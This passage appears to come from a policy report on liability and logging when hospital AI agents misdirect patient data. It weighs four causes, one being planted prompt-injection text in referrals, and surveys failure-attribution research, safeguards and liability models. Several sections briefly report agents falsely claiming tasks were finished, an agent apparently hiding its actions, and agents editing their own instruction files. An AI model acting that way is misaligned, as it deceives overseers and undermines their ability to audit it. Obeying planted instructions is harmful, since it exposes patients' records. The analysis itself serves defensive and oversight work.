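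Ordinary mistakes by hospital agents are much less likely to become public. HHS's public list of breaches covers only those affecting 500 or more people, so it would normally not include a case where an agent sent one patient's referral to the wrong home-care company. The hospital would have to describe what happened in a letter to the patient, but it could truthfully write that it had sent her information to the wrong provider, without mentioning that software had chosen the address.

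No hospital-approved agent sent patient data to an outsider by its own action in any of these incidents. The Ontario case partly resembles cause 1, because the hospital failed to close off access, and Serviceaide's open database resembles the misconfigured service in cause 3. None of the incidents resembles a fine-tuner's bad match or planted text in a referral, so for causes 2 and 4 a hospital or vendor has to rely on the statutes and on cases about other kinds of software.

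## How can anyone show whose failure caused the disclosure?

Suppose the outside company in the discharge example phones the hospital to ask why it is receiving referral letters, and forwards one. The letter begins "Dear care team", has a medication list attached and includes the name of the clinician whose login the agent uses.

The hospital cannot tell from the letter what went wrong, because the letter would look the same whether the agent took the address from an old note (cause 1), the fine-tuner's product confused two companies (cause 2), the messaging service misrouted a correctly addressed letter (cause 3), or planted text supplied the address (cause 4).

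### Records that separate the causes

An investigator would first compare the address in the agent's call to the messaging tool with the address in the service's delivery log. If they differ, the messaging service probably misrouted the letter. If they match, the agent supplied the wrong address, and the investigator has to find out where that address came from.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
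|---|---|---|
| Text the model received, including retrieved documents | Whether the address came from an old note or from planted text | The fine-tuner; the model developer, if it hosts the model and stores inputs |
| Model outputs and tool calls | The address the agent supplied | The fine-tuner |
| Results of the matching step | Whether the product confused two companies | The fine-tuner |
| Delivery log | Where the letter went | The tool provider |
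| Permissions and recipient limits in force that day | What the agent could open and whom it could write to | The hospital |
| Versions of the model, instructions and directory | Whether anyone can rebuild the agent as it was | The model developer, the fine-tuner and the hospital |

The hospital holds few of these records unless the product runs on the hospital's own machines, so it may need a contractual right to see the vendors' logs. The fine-tuner holds most of the records, including those most likely to show that it was at fault.

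Even complete records can implicate more than one party. Researchers who study failures in agent systems ask whether correcting a single step would have prevented the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps may have prevented it, and follows the convention of blaming the earliest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't, they blame that component.

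The two conventions can assign blame for the same disclosure to different companies. Suppose the fine-tuner's product picks the wrong home-care company, and the hospital's own software, which should reject any recipient outside an approved list, lets the message through. The first convention places the fault in the fine-tuner's matching step, and the second places it in the hospital's check. A court can hold both the fine-tuner and the hospital responsible. *ASCon* (2026), another method for tracing failures, is closer to the court's approach because it allows for several faulty components, each with its own faulty steps.

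### How well software can trace a failure

Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems working on research questions and software repairs. Experts labelled the component and the step responsible for each failure, and the researchers then tested whether language models could find them. These are the results for an agent that searched through the records:

| What the investigating agent had | Found the right component | Found the right step |
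|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record, including inputs and system settings | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The inputs and settings made a large difference, so a vendor that keeps only its agent's outgoing messages discards much of the useful evidence. The same researchers re-examined 184 failures from an earlier project, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which had recorded only outputs. Developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of these failures from those records.

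These rates are too low for a court to give the tool's answer much weight by itself. But they probably understate what an investigator could now do, because the models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, date from 2025 or earlier. A wrong address should also be easier to trace than a mistake in a long chain of reasoning, because the investigator can search the records for it. The experts found the harder cases difficult too. Before they discussed them, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

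### When the log names a clinician

Brinsa reports that 35% of organisations in the Imprivata survey ran agents in clinical workflows under a delegated clinical identity, such as a doctor's login. Another 46% used both delegated identities and service accounts, which are logins created for software, and 16% used only service accounts. In total, 81% used clinicians' identities at least some of the time.

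These figures are approximate at best. Brinsa notes that Imprivata's methodology page omits the survey's dates, response rate, weighting, questions and recruitment method. Most of the organisations had no agents in production, so many answers may describe pilots or plans.

If a nurse opens a patient's record at 9:40 and an agent using her login opens it again at 9:52, the log shows two visits by the nurse. If the agent opened 1,200 records in ten minutes, the speed would show that a person hadn't done it, but speed can't show who sent a single misdirected referral. The nurse may have to convince her employer that she didn't send it.

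HIPAA's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (eCFR) also requires procedures to verify that whoever seeks access "is the one claimed". HHS could argue that an agent using a doctor's login fails this test. The hospital would reply that the doctor authorised the agent, as she might authorise any software that works in her name. HHS has the better argument if the hospital's systems cannot distinguish the agent from the doctor, because an HHS newsletter (2017) described audit trails as covering both application processes and users.

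A better log entry would record the agent under its own identity and name the clinician it was working for. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, recommends a unique identity for every agent, with documented capabilities and limits (summarised in Imprivata, 2026). Hospital leaders don't agree on how to do this. About 20% of the survey's respondents wanted dedicated agent identities within existing systems, 12% wanted a new class of identity, and 48% thought their current approach was mostly sufficient with some changes, according to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026).

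Giving the nurse and the agent separate identities would show that the nurse was not at fault, but it would not show which company was. The agent sent the referral under the same identity whichever of the four causes was responsible.

A hospital may also have no useful logs for a tool it has never registered. In another survey, 70% of 151 health care leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge (Pogorelec, 2026, *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*).

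### Rerunning the agent

Engineers can often reproduce an error in ordinary software by repeating the input. An agent may respond differently to the same input, because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. The agent may also have changed since the disclosure. A developer that hosts a model can update or retire it, and the fine-tuner may have rewritten the agent's instructions the same week.

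The agent may have changed its own instructions since the disclosure. The nine agents that Maiti describes ran on a framework that lets an agent edit the files containing its operating instructions, and the machines had different versions of some supporting software. An investigator who examined such an agent a month later could be testing a different version from the one that sent the records.

The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, recommends keeping enough information to repeat a decision, including the inputs, the data passed between intermediate steps and the settings that control randomness. The agency also wants organisations to decide when each update goes live and to be able to return to an earlier version. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can follow this advice more easily because it can keep an exact copy of the model for as long as it likes.

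Reruns can produce useful evidence even when the results vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators run the rebuilt agent 200 times with the suspicious referral and it writes to the outside company 60 times. They delete the planted text and run the agent another 200 times, and it never writes to that company. The true rate without the text is then probably below 1.5%, compared with about 30% when the text is present. At those rates, the planted text would account for at least 95% of such disclosures.

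The investigators could then restore the planted text and limit the agent to approved recipients. If the agent never sent patient data to the outside company in those runs either, the missing limit was also necessary for the disclosure. The hospital and the fine-tuner would still have to argue over whose job it was to set that limit.

The agent's own explanation of why it sent the referral cannot replace this evidence. Maiti cites experiments in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. The software around the model should therefore produce the logs, and the agent should be unable to alter them. Bettelheim reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thought OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal had appeared to try to hide what it had done.

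### What the rules require companies to record

HIPAA requires hospitals and business associates to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic PHI. The rule does not specify what a log entry must contain. A log showing that a user opened a record at 9:52 might satisfy it, even though it would not show which text led the agent to the wrong address. HIPAA also requires organisations to keep certain security documentation for six years, but it is unclear whether that period applies to raw activity logs.

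The AEPD's advice is much closer to what an investigator needs. The agency recommends logging the information that the agent's reasoning processes use, the sources they consult and the services they call, including inputs and outputs. It also recommends keeping a record of designs, decisions and operating events that is protected against tampering. This is guidance on complying with the GDPR, which does not itself list these records.

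The EU's AI Act will require logs only for high-risk systems, which leaves out an agent that just books transport or sends referrals a doctor has already ordered. The Act's six-month minimum retention period may also be too short. Serviceaide wrote to patients 232 days after their information first became public. If a company in that position had deleted each log entry after six months, the first day's entries would have been gone seven weeks before it wrote to patients.

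Vendors sometimes have no logs because their customers asked them not to keep any. To protect confidentiality, a hospital may arrange for the model developer to delete inputs and outputs as soon as it has processed them, which the industry calls zero data retention. HIPAA can also leave a vendor without logs, since a BAA must require the vendor to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends, if feasible. A hospital that dismisses its fine-tuner after a disclosure should therefore ask for the logs back before the fine-tuner destroys them.

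### Who loses when records are missing

The effect of a missing log depends on who has to prove what.

| Dispute | Who has the burden of proof | Who is likely to lose without logs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether patients must receive notice under HIPAA | The hospital or business associate | The hospital or business associate, which must treat the disclosure as a breach |
| HIPAA penalty | HHS | HHS, on whose error caused the disclosure; the organisation, if it should have kept the logs |
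| Patients' negligence claim in the United States | The patients | The patients |
| Patients' GDPR claim against the hospital | The hospital, on whether it was responsible | The hospital |
| The hospital's claim to recover money from a vendor | The hospital | The hospital |

The first row comes from eCFR's *§ 164.414 Administrative requirements and burden of proof*. If the messaging service has no record of whether anyone opened the files, the hospital will struggle to show a low probability that the data was compromised. It must then be able to prove that it gave every required notice.

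American patients suffer most from missing logs, although they had no say in whether anyone kept them. A federal court can order a remedy if a company lost electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. But the court can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that routinely deleted its logs before anyone discovered the disclosure would normally face no sanction.

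Two California cases offer patients some help. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the state's Supreme Court let him call on everyone who had been in charge of him to explain it. The discharge patients know just as little about what happened to their records, but courts have rarely extended the rule beyond medical treatment. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit a third man. The court required each hunter to prove he had not caused the injury. That reasoning applies only if every defendant was careless, but under cause 3 the fine-tuner and the hospital may have done nothing wrong.

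Under the European product liability directive, a product can be presumed defective if the company withholds evidence, but only if the company has that evidence. A fine-tuner that kept logs must hand them over, but one that never kept any might avoid the presumption. The directive's preamble partly closes this gap by allowing a product to be presumed defective if it lacks logging required by law. If the law doesn't require an agent's activity to be logged, an injured patient would have to rely on the rules for technically complex cases.

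A European hospital may have to compensate patients if it cannot prove that it was not responsible for the disclosure. It may then be unable to recover the money from the fine-tuner, because it would have to prove that the fine-tuner was responsible.

### Keeping logs while holding less patient data

A full log of an agent's inputs is another copy of the patients' records. If an agent handles 20,000 referrals a year and the fine-tuner keeps every input for a year, the log will hold up to 20,000 patients' details, and few hospitals will think to protect it. An intruder who reached the log would cause a far larger disclosure than the one it was meant to explain.

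The AEPD's guidance recommends extensive logging, but it also lists excessive retention as a threat. Its suggested measures include strict retention periods and selective policies against keeping logs.

Much of the evidence contains little clinical information. Investigators could identify cause 3, and tell whether the hospital had set any limits, from just the address in the tool call, the delivery log, the permissions in force and the version numbers. The log could also record the name and version of each document the agent read, without copying the text. If the hospital keeps the original referrals and a history of changes to each patient's record, investigators could then rebuild most of the model's input.

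This approach would miss anything that existed only while the agent was working, such as a web page that has since changed or a note in the agent's memory. To capture those, the fine-tuner could also keep full inputs for a short time, such as 90 days. It would then hold about 4,900 referrals at once instead of 20,000, and it could preserve the relevant ones as soon as someone reported a problem. A hospital that learned of a disclosure on day 91 would have only the shorter log. It could probably still identify a misrouted message but might be unable to tell planted text from a bad match.

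## Does the allocation of liability lead to safer agents?

Liability can compensate patients and give companies a reason to prevent further disclosures. *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work, says that before the 1960s economists asked only how best to compensate accident victims. Calabresi and others then asked who could avoid an accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed holding liable whichever party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison.

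This test works well when one party can prevent the harm alone. With AI agents, the hospital, the fine-tuner and the model developer can each reduce the risk, but none can eliminate it, so each needs a reason to act.

Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines the right level of care as the one that minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. A company should therefore keep spending on care until another dollar saves only one dollar of expected loss.

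Both rules can produce that level of care, but they affect the amount of risky activity differently. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxi drivers. If careful drivers aren't liable for accidents, fares don't include the cost of the accidents that still happen, so people take too many taxis. Under negligence, a hospital that meets the standard of care would likewise ignore the remaining misdirected messages when deciding whether its agent should send 2,000 or 20,000 referrals a year. Under strict liability, it would have to take them into account because it would pay for the harm they cause.

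### A model with one developer and 1,000 hospitals

Suppose a disclosure costs $5 million and each hospital has a 4% chance of one each year, for an expected loss of $200,000 a year per hospital. A hospital can restrict its agent to approved recipients for $30,000 a year, which halves the chance. The developer can spend $2 million once to train the model to better resist planted instructions, which halves whatever chance remains. The training serves 1,000 hospitals, so it costs $2,000 per hospital even if a new model replaces this one after a year.

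Both measures are worth their cost. The hospital's limit cuts the chance from 4% to 2% and saves $100,000 a year. The training then cuts it to 1% and saves another $50,000 per hospital, or $50 million across all 1,000. Whether anyone adopts them depends on who pays for a disclosure:

| Who pays for a disclosure | Hospital sets the limit? | Developer does the training? | Yearly chance | Yearly cost per hospital, including prevention |
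|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital pays everything | Yes | No | 2% | $130,000 |
| The hospital recovers 20% from the developer | Yes | Yes | 1% | $82,000 |
| A cap limits what the hospital recovers to $20,000 | Yes | No | 2% | $130,000 |
| The developer pays everything | No | Yes | 2% | $102,000 |

If the hospital bore all the liability, the developer would pay the full cost of the training and get none of the savings. No single hospital would pay $2 million to save $50,000 a year.

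If the hospital can recover 20% of its loss, each disclosure costs the developer $1 million. The training prevents ten disclosures a year among the 1,000 hospitals, so it saves the developer $10 million. With a cap of $20,000 per disclosure, the training saves the developer only $200,000, a tenth of what it costs. With a $200,000 cap, the developer would break even in the first year, but it would still refuse an equally effective measure that cost $10 million, even though that measure would save hospitals $50 million.

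If the developer pays for the whole loss, the hospital has no reason to set a limit. With these figures, both parties act only if the developer's share is between 4% and 40%. Below 4%, the training costs the developer more than it saves in a year. Above 40%, the limit saves the hospital less than $30,000. A court could remove the upper threshold by making a hospital bear the whole loss whenever it had failed to set a limit.

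The percentages are invented, and real hospitals and developers don't know theirs. But a developer with many customers may need only a small share of the liability to make training worthwhile, because training reduces what it owes at every hospital.

### Can hospitals recognise a safer model?

The first row of the table assumes that hospitals cannot tell how safe a model is. If they could, each would pay up to $50,000 a year more for the safer model, and the developer would do the training even if it were not liable to anyone.

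In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) study dangerous products in general. They find that if users can pay for the harm they do to others, it is best to make only the users liable, because they will take care and demand safe products. If users cannot pay in full, the manufacturer should cover the shortfall. But the model assumes that buyers can see exactly how safe each product is.

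Shavell's 1980 paper shows that when buyers know only the average risk, sellers have no reason to spend more on safety. If diners cannot tell which restaurants are clean, for example, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. Hospitals are more like these diners than like Hay and Spier's buyers, because the published tests do not show how safe a particular new product is.

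*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that developer liability makes agents safer. In its model of an AI provider and the firms that build on its service, making the provider liable for accidents leaves everyone's safety investment and profits unchanged, because the provider raises its fees to cover the liability. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, which hospitals can download without paying a fee. It may also fail if a hospital cannot tell whether a higher fee pays for better training or covers a higher expected number of accidents.

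### When the fine-tuner cannot pay

A company that cannot pay the full cost of a disclosure has less reason to prevent one. Shavell (1986) calls such a company "judgment proof". A company with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because that is the most it can lose.

Suppose a fine-tuner with $1 million in assets could add its own check on recipients for $30,000 a year, cutting the chance of a $5 million disclosure from 4% to 2%. The check would save $100,000 a year in expected losses. Under strict liability, however, the fine-tuner can pay no more than its $1 million in assets, so the check reduces its expected payment only from $40,000 to $20,000. Because that saving is less than the cost of the check, the fine-tuner does not add it.

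Under negligence, the fine-tuner is not liable if it adds the check, so it does so to save the whole $40,000. This is why Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence. The advantage disappears if the fine-tuner has less than $750,000, because its expected payment is then below $30,000 under either rule. The advantage also depends on courts being able to determine what proper care required, which is still difficult for prompt injection.

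### Did liability make health data safer?

HHS made business associates directly liable under HIPAA in 2013, so breaches before and after the change can be compared. *Profiles in patient privacy protection* (Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) examined 1,819 large breaches reported between October 2009 and January 2017 and estimated that the change had prevented 165 breaches at business associates.

That estimate depends heavily on the comparison with covered entities. Breaches at business associates fell only from 3.57 to 2.84 a month, a change that was not statistically significant. Breaches at health care providers rose from 13.27 to 22.57 a month, and Yaraghi and Gopal assume that business associates would otherwise have followed a similar trend. In their simpler comparison of averages, breaches at business associates would therefore have more than tripled, to 12.87 a month, while those at providers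 rose by 70%.

Providers are also a doubtful comparison group because the 2013 rule affected them too. *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (Subramanian, Sengupta and Xu, 2024) lists a revised standard for reporting breaches among the rule's changes. If providers reported more incidents as a result, the comparison would overstate how many breaches the rule had prevented at business associates.

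Ignatovski (2026), in *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*, also counted hospital-reported breaches that involved a business associate. They made up 22.1% of large breaches in 2009–2013, 20.9% in 2014–2019 and 36.6% in 2020–2025. Their number rose from about 50 a year in 2010–2013 to about 75 a year in 2014–2019. Hospitals were moving more data to outside companies at the time, so the rule may still have prevented some breaches, but these figures make a large effect unlikely.

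Subramanian and colleagues found that stricter state laws had no significant effect either (P = 0.50), although elsewhere they describe states with stronger protection as doing far better. They measured the number of people affected by breaches, which is a crude measure of how careful hospitals were because it depends partly on the size of the database a hacker happens to reach.

Weak enforcement may explain some of these results. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* calculated in March 2025 that HHS had penalised or settled with only 0.001% of HIPAA-regulated organisations since January 2024. Most of those organisations had no large breach, so the figure understates a hospital's chance of a penalty after one. The 20 enforcement actions the firm reviewed are better compared with the 535 large breaches that Ignatovski counted for 2024 alone.

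The penalties are also small. HHS settled with four organisations for a total of $1,165,000, or about $291,000 each, after ransomware attacks affecting 427,000 people (Lopez, *OCR Imposes $1,165,000 in HIPAA Penalties on Four Covered Entities*). That is $2.73 per person affected. *Four Healthcare Orgs Fined for Risk Analysis Failures* (HIPAA Guide, 2026) dates the announcement to 23 April.

If HHS penalises one large breach in 25 by that average amount, a hospital with a 4% yearly chance of a breach faces an expected penalty of 4% × 4% × $291,000, or about $466 a year. Halving the chance of a breach would save it $233, far less than the $30,000 cost of the recipient limit. The settlements also required corrective action plans, which can cost more than the payment. Even so, most of the hospital's reason to prevent a disclosure must come from the cost of investigators, breach letters and lawsuits.

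These studies mostly cover hackers and stolen equipment. They say little directly about how vendors would respond to liability for an agent's messages.

### Liability and the person who approves

Liability can also make people check an AI system's output less carefully. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor deciding whether to follow an AI diagnosis that comes without an explanation. She bears the full liability if she overrides a correct diagnosis, but may share it with the manufacturer if she follows a wrong one.

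Suppose a doctor bears the full $100,000 liability if she wrongly overrides an AI's diagnosis, but only a $20,000 share if she follows a wrong one. If the AI is right with probability p, following it costs her (1 − p) × $20,000 on average, and overriding it costs p × $100,000. These are equal when p is one sixth, so a doctor who cared only about liability would follow an AI that was right 17% of the time. The payoffs are hypothetical, and a real doctor also cares about the patient. But a nurse who reviews an agent's referrals could face the same pressure to approve them if she alone is liable for delaying a discharge and only shares liability for sending a referral to the wrong recipient.

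Wei and colleagues propose giving doctors an explanation they can assess. A discharge agent could show the nurse which order it is fulfilling, where it found the recipient's address and whether the hospital has sent data to that recipient before.

### Safety measures and who can adopt them

The AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard for agents. It grew out of a 2021 rule for browser security, and Meta has published a version for AI agents. An agent should not do all three of the following without supervision:

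- process material that an outsider could have tampered with
- access sensitive information
- act automatically, for example by sending a message or changing its own memory

The discharge agent breaks this rule because it reads incoming referrals, opens patient records and sends messages. The hospital could fix this in three ways. It could require a person to approve the agent's actions, including changes to its memory. It could let the agent act automatically but give it only information whose integrity the hospital can guarantee, which is difficult because patient records often contain text copied from outside letters. Or it could let the agent read referrals and book appointments without opening any records.

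The Rule of 2 mainly addresses cause 4, where someone plants an instruction. An agent that reads only trusted material can still confuse two home-care companies, so the hospital needs other measures too.

| Measure | Who can adopt it | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-recipient list | The hospital maintains it; the fine-tuner or tool provider enforces it | Messages to strangers, as in causes 1 and 4 | The agent can still choose the wrong company on the list |
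| Access to one patient's record for one task | The hospital sets it; the fine-tuner and the records connector must support it | Bulk disclosure under any cause that starts with the agent | One patient's record can still go astray |
| Human approval before sending | The fine-tuner builds it; the hospital provides the staff | Wrong recipients under causes 1, 2 and 4 | Busy staff may approve without checking |
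| Training against planted instructions | The model developer | Cause 4 | The model may still obey some of them |
| Checking the delivery account against the address | The tool provider | Cause 3 | It does not detect an address that was wrong from the start |

Software outside the model should enforce the recipient list, so that planted text cannot get the agent to bypass it. In the system that Maiti describes, the network is meant to block and log any connection to an unapproved destination. Someone has to keep the list current, because services change their network addresses and staff need exceptions for new tasks. A network list isn't enough for a discharge agent, because an agent that can reach the messaging service could use it to write to anyone. The service or the fine-tuner's software must therefore check each recipient as well.

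If staff spent 30 seconds approving each referral, 20,000 referrals a year would take 167 hours. If the hospital required approval only for referrals to recipients it had never used before, and these were 2% of the total, approval would take just over three hours a year. But nobody would then catch a referral sent to the wrong company if the hospital had used that company before.

Security measures can also harm patients by slowing care. Alder, editor of The HIPAA Journal, reported on a study in which deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by 0.23 to 0.36 percentage points after a hospital data breach, or two to four extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The researchers advised hospitals to make sure new security measures did not unduly impede clinicians. Disruption from the breach itself could also explain some of the increase, but a hospital should still be wary of adding an approval step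 to urgent referrals.

Most of these measures require the hospital and the fine-tuner to cooperate. The hospital cannot limit who receives data if the fine-tuner's product has no setting for it, and the fine-tuner cannot know which home-care companies the hospital trusts. If a rule makes only one of them pay for a disclosure, the other has little reason to do its part.

### Making the hospital pay first

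Under hospital-first liability, patients could claim from the hospital whatever the cause of the disclosure, which would spare them from having to find out which vendor was at fault. The hospital also decides whether to use the agent, and strict liability would make the hospital consider the remaining risk of each task it automates.

The main objection is that vendors have little reason to improve their products when hospitals can neither judge safety before buying nor recover money afterwards, as is often the case now.

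Hospitals might also adopt agents more slowly, which is good only if the agents are worse than the staff they would replace. Suppose clerks misdirect one referral in 500 and an agent misdirects one in 1,000. If the law charged hospitals more for an agent's mistake than for a clerk's, a hospital might keep the clerks and misdirect twice as many referrals as the agent would. The same liability rule should therefore apply to mistakes by clerks and agents.

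*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) shows that the effect of liability on adoption can be hard to predict. In its model, an AI tool works less well for disadvantaged patients, and doctors are liable if they rely on it and the treatment is inappropriate. As liability increases, doctors can first overuse the tool less, then underuse it, then overuse it again, because the AI firm changes its design in response. Greater liability can also leave the disadvantaged patients with less access to AI. The model concerns treatment rather than privacy, but hospitals could similarly withhold discharge agents from patients whose records would create the most liability if disclosed.

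### Making the developer pay

The best argument for developer liability is that one improvement to a model can protect every hospital that uses it. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for a "reasonable AI developer" standard, under which courts would compare a developer with a prudent expert. The developer's safeguards, training choices and provision for human oversight would be evidence of whether it had taken enough care.

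The developer mainly objects that it cannot control a hospital's settings. If it had to pay for every disclosure, it would probably charge careful and careless hospitals the same higher fee, so a hospital would gain nothing from limiting what the agent can do. Hay and Spier warn that careful customers may be the first to leave when the price rises. A developer of open-weight models might respond by forbidding medical use, but it could not enforce the ban.

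A negligence standard answers much of this objection, because a developer that had trained its model properly would owe nothing for a hospital's careless settings. Proof would still be a problem. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, about 32 a year. They argue that injured patients tend to sue the doctor or hospital because defects in the technology are hard to prove. The EU's new presumptions of defect should help patients with physical injuries, but they don't cover a pure data leak.

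### Sharing the liability

The GDPR already makes each responsible party liable to the patient for the full damages, a rule known as joint and several liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes the same rule for American cases in which two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and caused a single harm. It warns that jurors may blame the AI's user, who often has less money than the company that deployed the AI. From its experiments with mock jurors, it concludes that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make a richer company pay. It accepts that the rule might slow deployment.

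Shared liability can preserve everyone's incentives if the final shares reflect what each party could have prevented. Dillbary describes an argument by the law-and-economics scholars William Landes and Richard Posner that, when only one party needs to take care, courts can hold both liable at first and then use indemnity to move the cost to the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests dividing liability according to control. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's authority, privacy breaches the agent causes and missing logs. The account holder would answer for misusing the agent or knowingly overriding required warnings.

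The main objection to joint liability is that a solvent party may have to pay an insolvent party's share, as the hospital might have to pay the fine-tuner's. *Joint Tortfeasors* concludes that neither joint nor separate liability is always better, and that their effect on deterrence depends on how much the defendants can pay.

Shared liability would also change little for a developer if a contract let the hospital recover only a small sum from it. Legislators could set a minimum liability for a company's own errors that no contract could lower. In the model above, a minimum of 20% would be enough to make the developer invest, and the hospital would still have a reason to limit recipients.

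### Safe harbours and hidden incidents

A safe harbour protects an organisation from some liability if it follows specified practices. HIPAA already has one for encryption, so a hospital does not have to notify patients when it loses data that nobody else can read. Thefts fell from 68% of large breaches in 2010 to under 2% in 2024, according to Ignatovski, who attributes the change to the move from physical media to networks. Encryption may also have contributed, both by protecting the data on stolen laptops and by removing the duty to report the thefts. Encryption would not help if a discharge agent sent readable records to the wrong company.

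A safe harbour for agents could require a recipient list, access limited to one patient and task, and independent tests with planted instructions. Its main advantage is certainty, because a fine-tuner would know what to build and a rural hospital would know what to ask for. But attackers can change their methods faster than a regulator can update a standard, and a company that has met the standard has less reason to do more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues against blanket immunity in return for certification, which it describes as a cruder substitute for liability insurance.

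*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors for choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and administrative costs. Patients with small losses rarely sue and fine-tuners may be unable to pay, which favours safety rules, but vendors know more than HHS about their own agents, which favours liability. A sensible compromise would require a few basic safety measures and keep liability for failures they do not address.

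Greater liability may also lead organisations to hide incidents or avoid looking for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how companies and their insurers may call in lawyers before safety engineers, then keep an investigation's findings secret so that they cannot be used as evidence of negligence. Other hospitals then cannot learn from the mistake. This is a serious risk with agents, because a hospital may discover a misdirected referral only if someone checks the logs. The paper recommends disclosure requirements and a government database that accepts anonymous reports. A safe harbour could also reduce penalties for organisations that had kept proper logs and reported promptly, without affecting patients' right to compensation.

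### Compulsory insurance

Companies with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's 1986 example, a firm with $30,000 that bought $100,000 of coverage would spend 70% of its premium on losses it would never have had to pay. A law could require fine-tuners to buy insurance before selling agents to hospitals. *Delegation Rights* suggests insurance or a bond for high-risk agent providers.

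Insurance would also encourage prevention if the insurer could see what the fine-tuner did. If the fine-tuner with $1 million in assets had to insure against the full $5 million loss, the premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, would be $200,000 without the recipient check and $100,000 with it. The fine-tuner would spend $30,000 on the check to save $100,000. If the insurer could not tell whether the check was working, it would charge the same premium either way, and the fine-tuner would have no reason to add it.

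*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion for the general case, that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot. An insurer can test a recipient list fairly easily by trying to send a message to an address that is not on it, but would find it much harder to judge whether nurses read the messages they approve.

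The main objection is that compulsory insurance could keep small companies out of the market. A start-up with a safer product might be unable to afford even the $100,000 premium, and insurers have little experience to justify a lower one. The requirement would also fail if insurers excluded AI from their policies, so legislators would have to require policies to cover an agent's mistakes.
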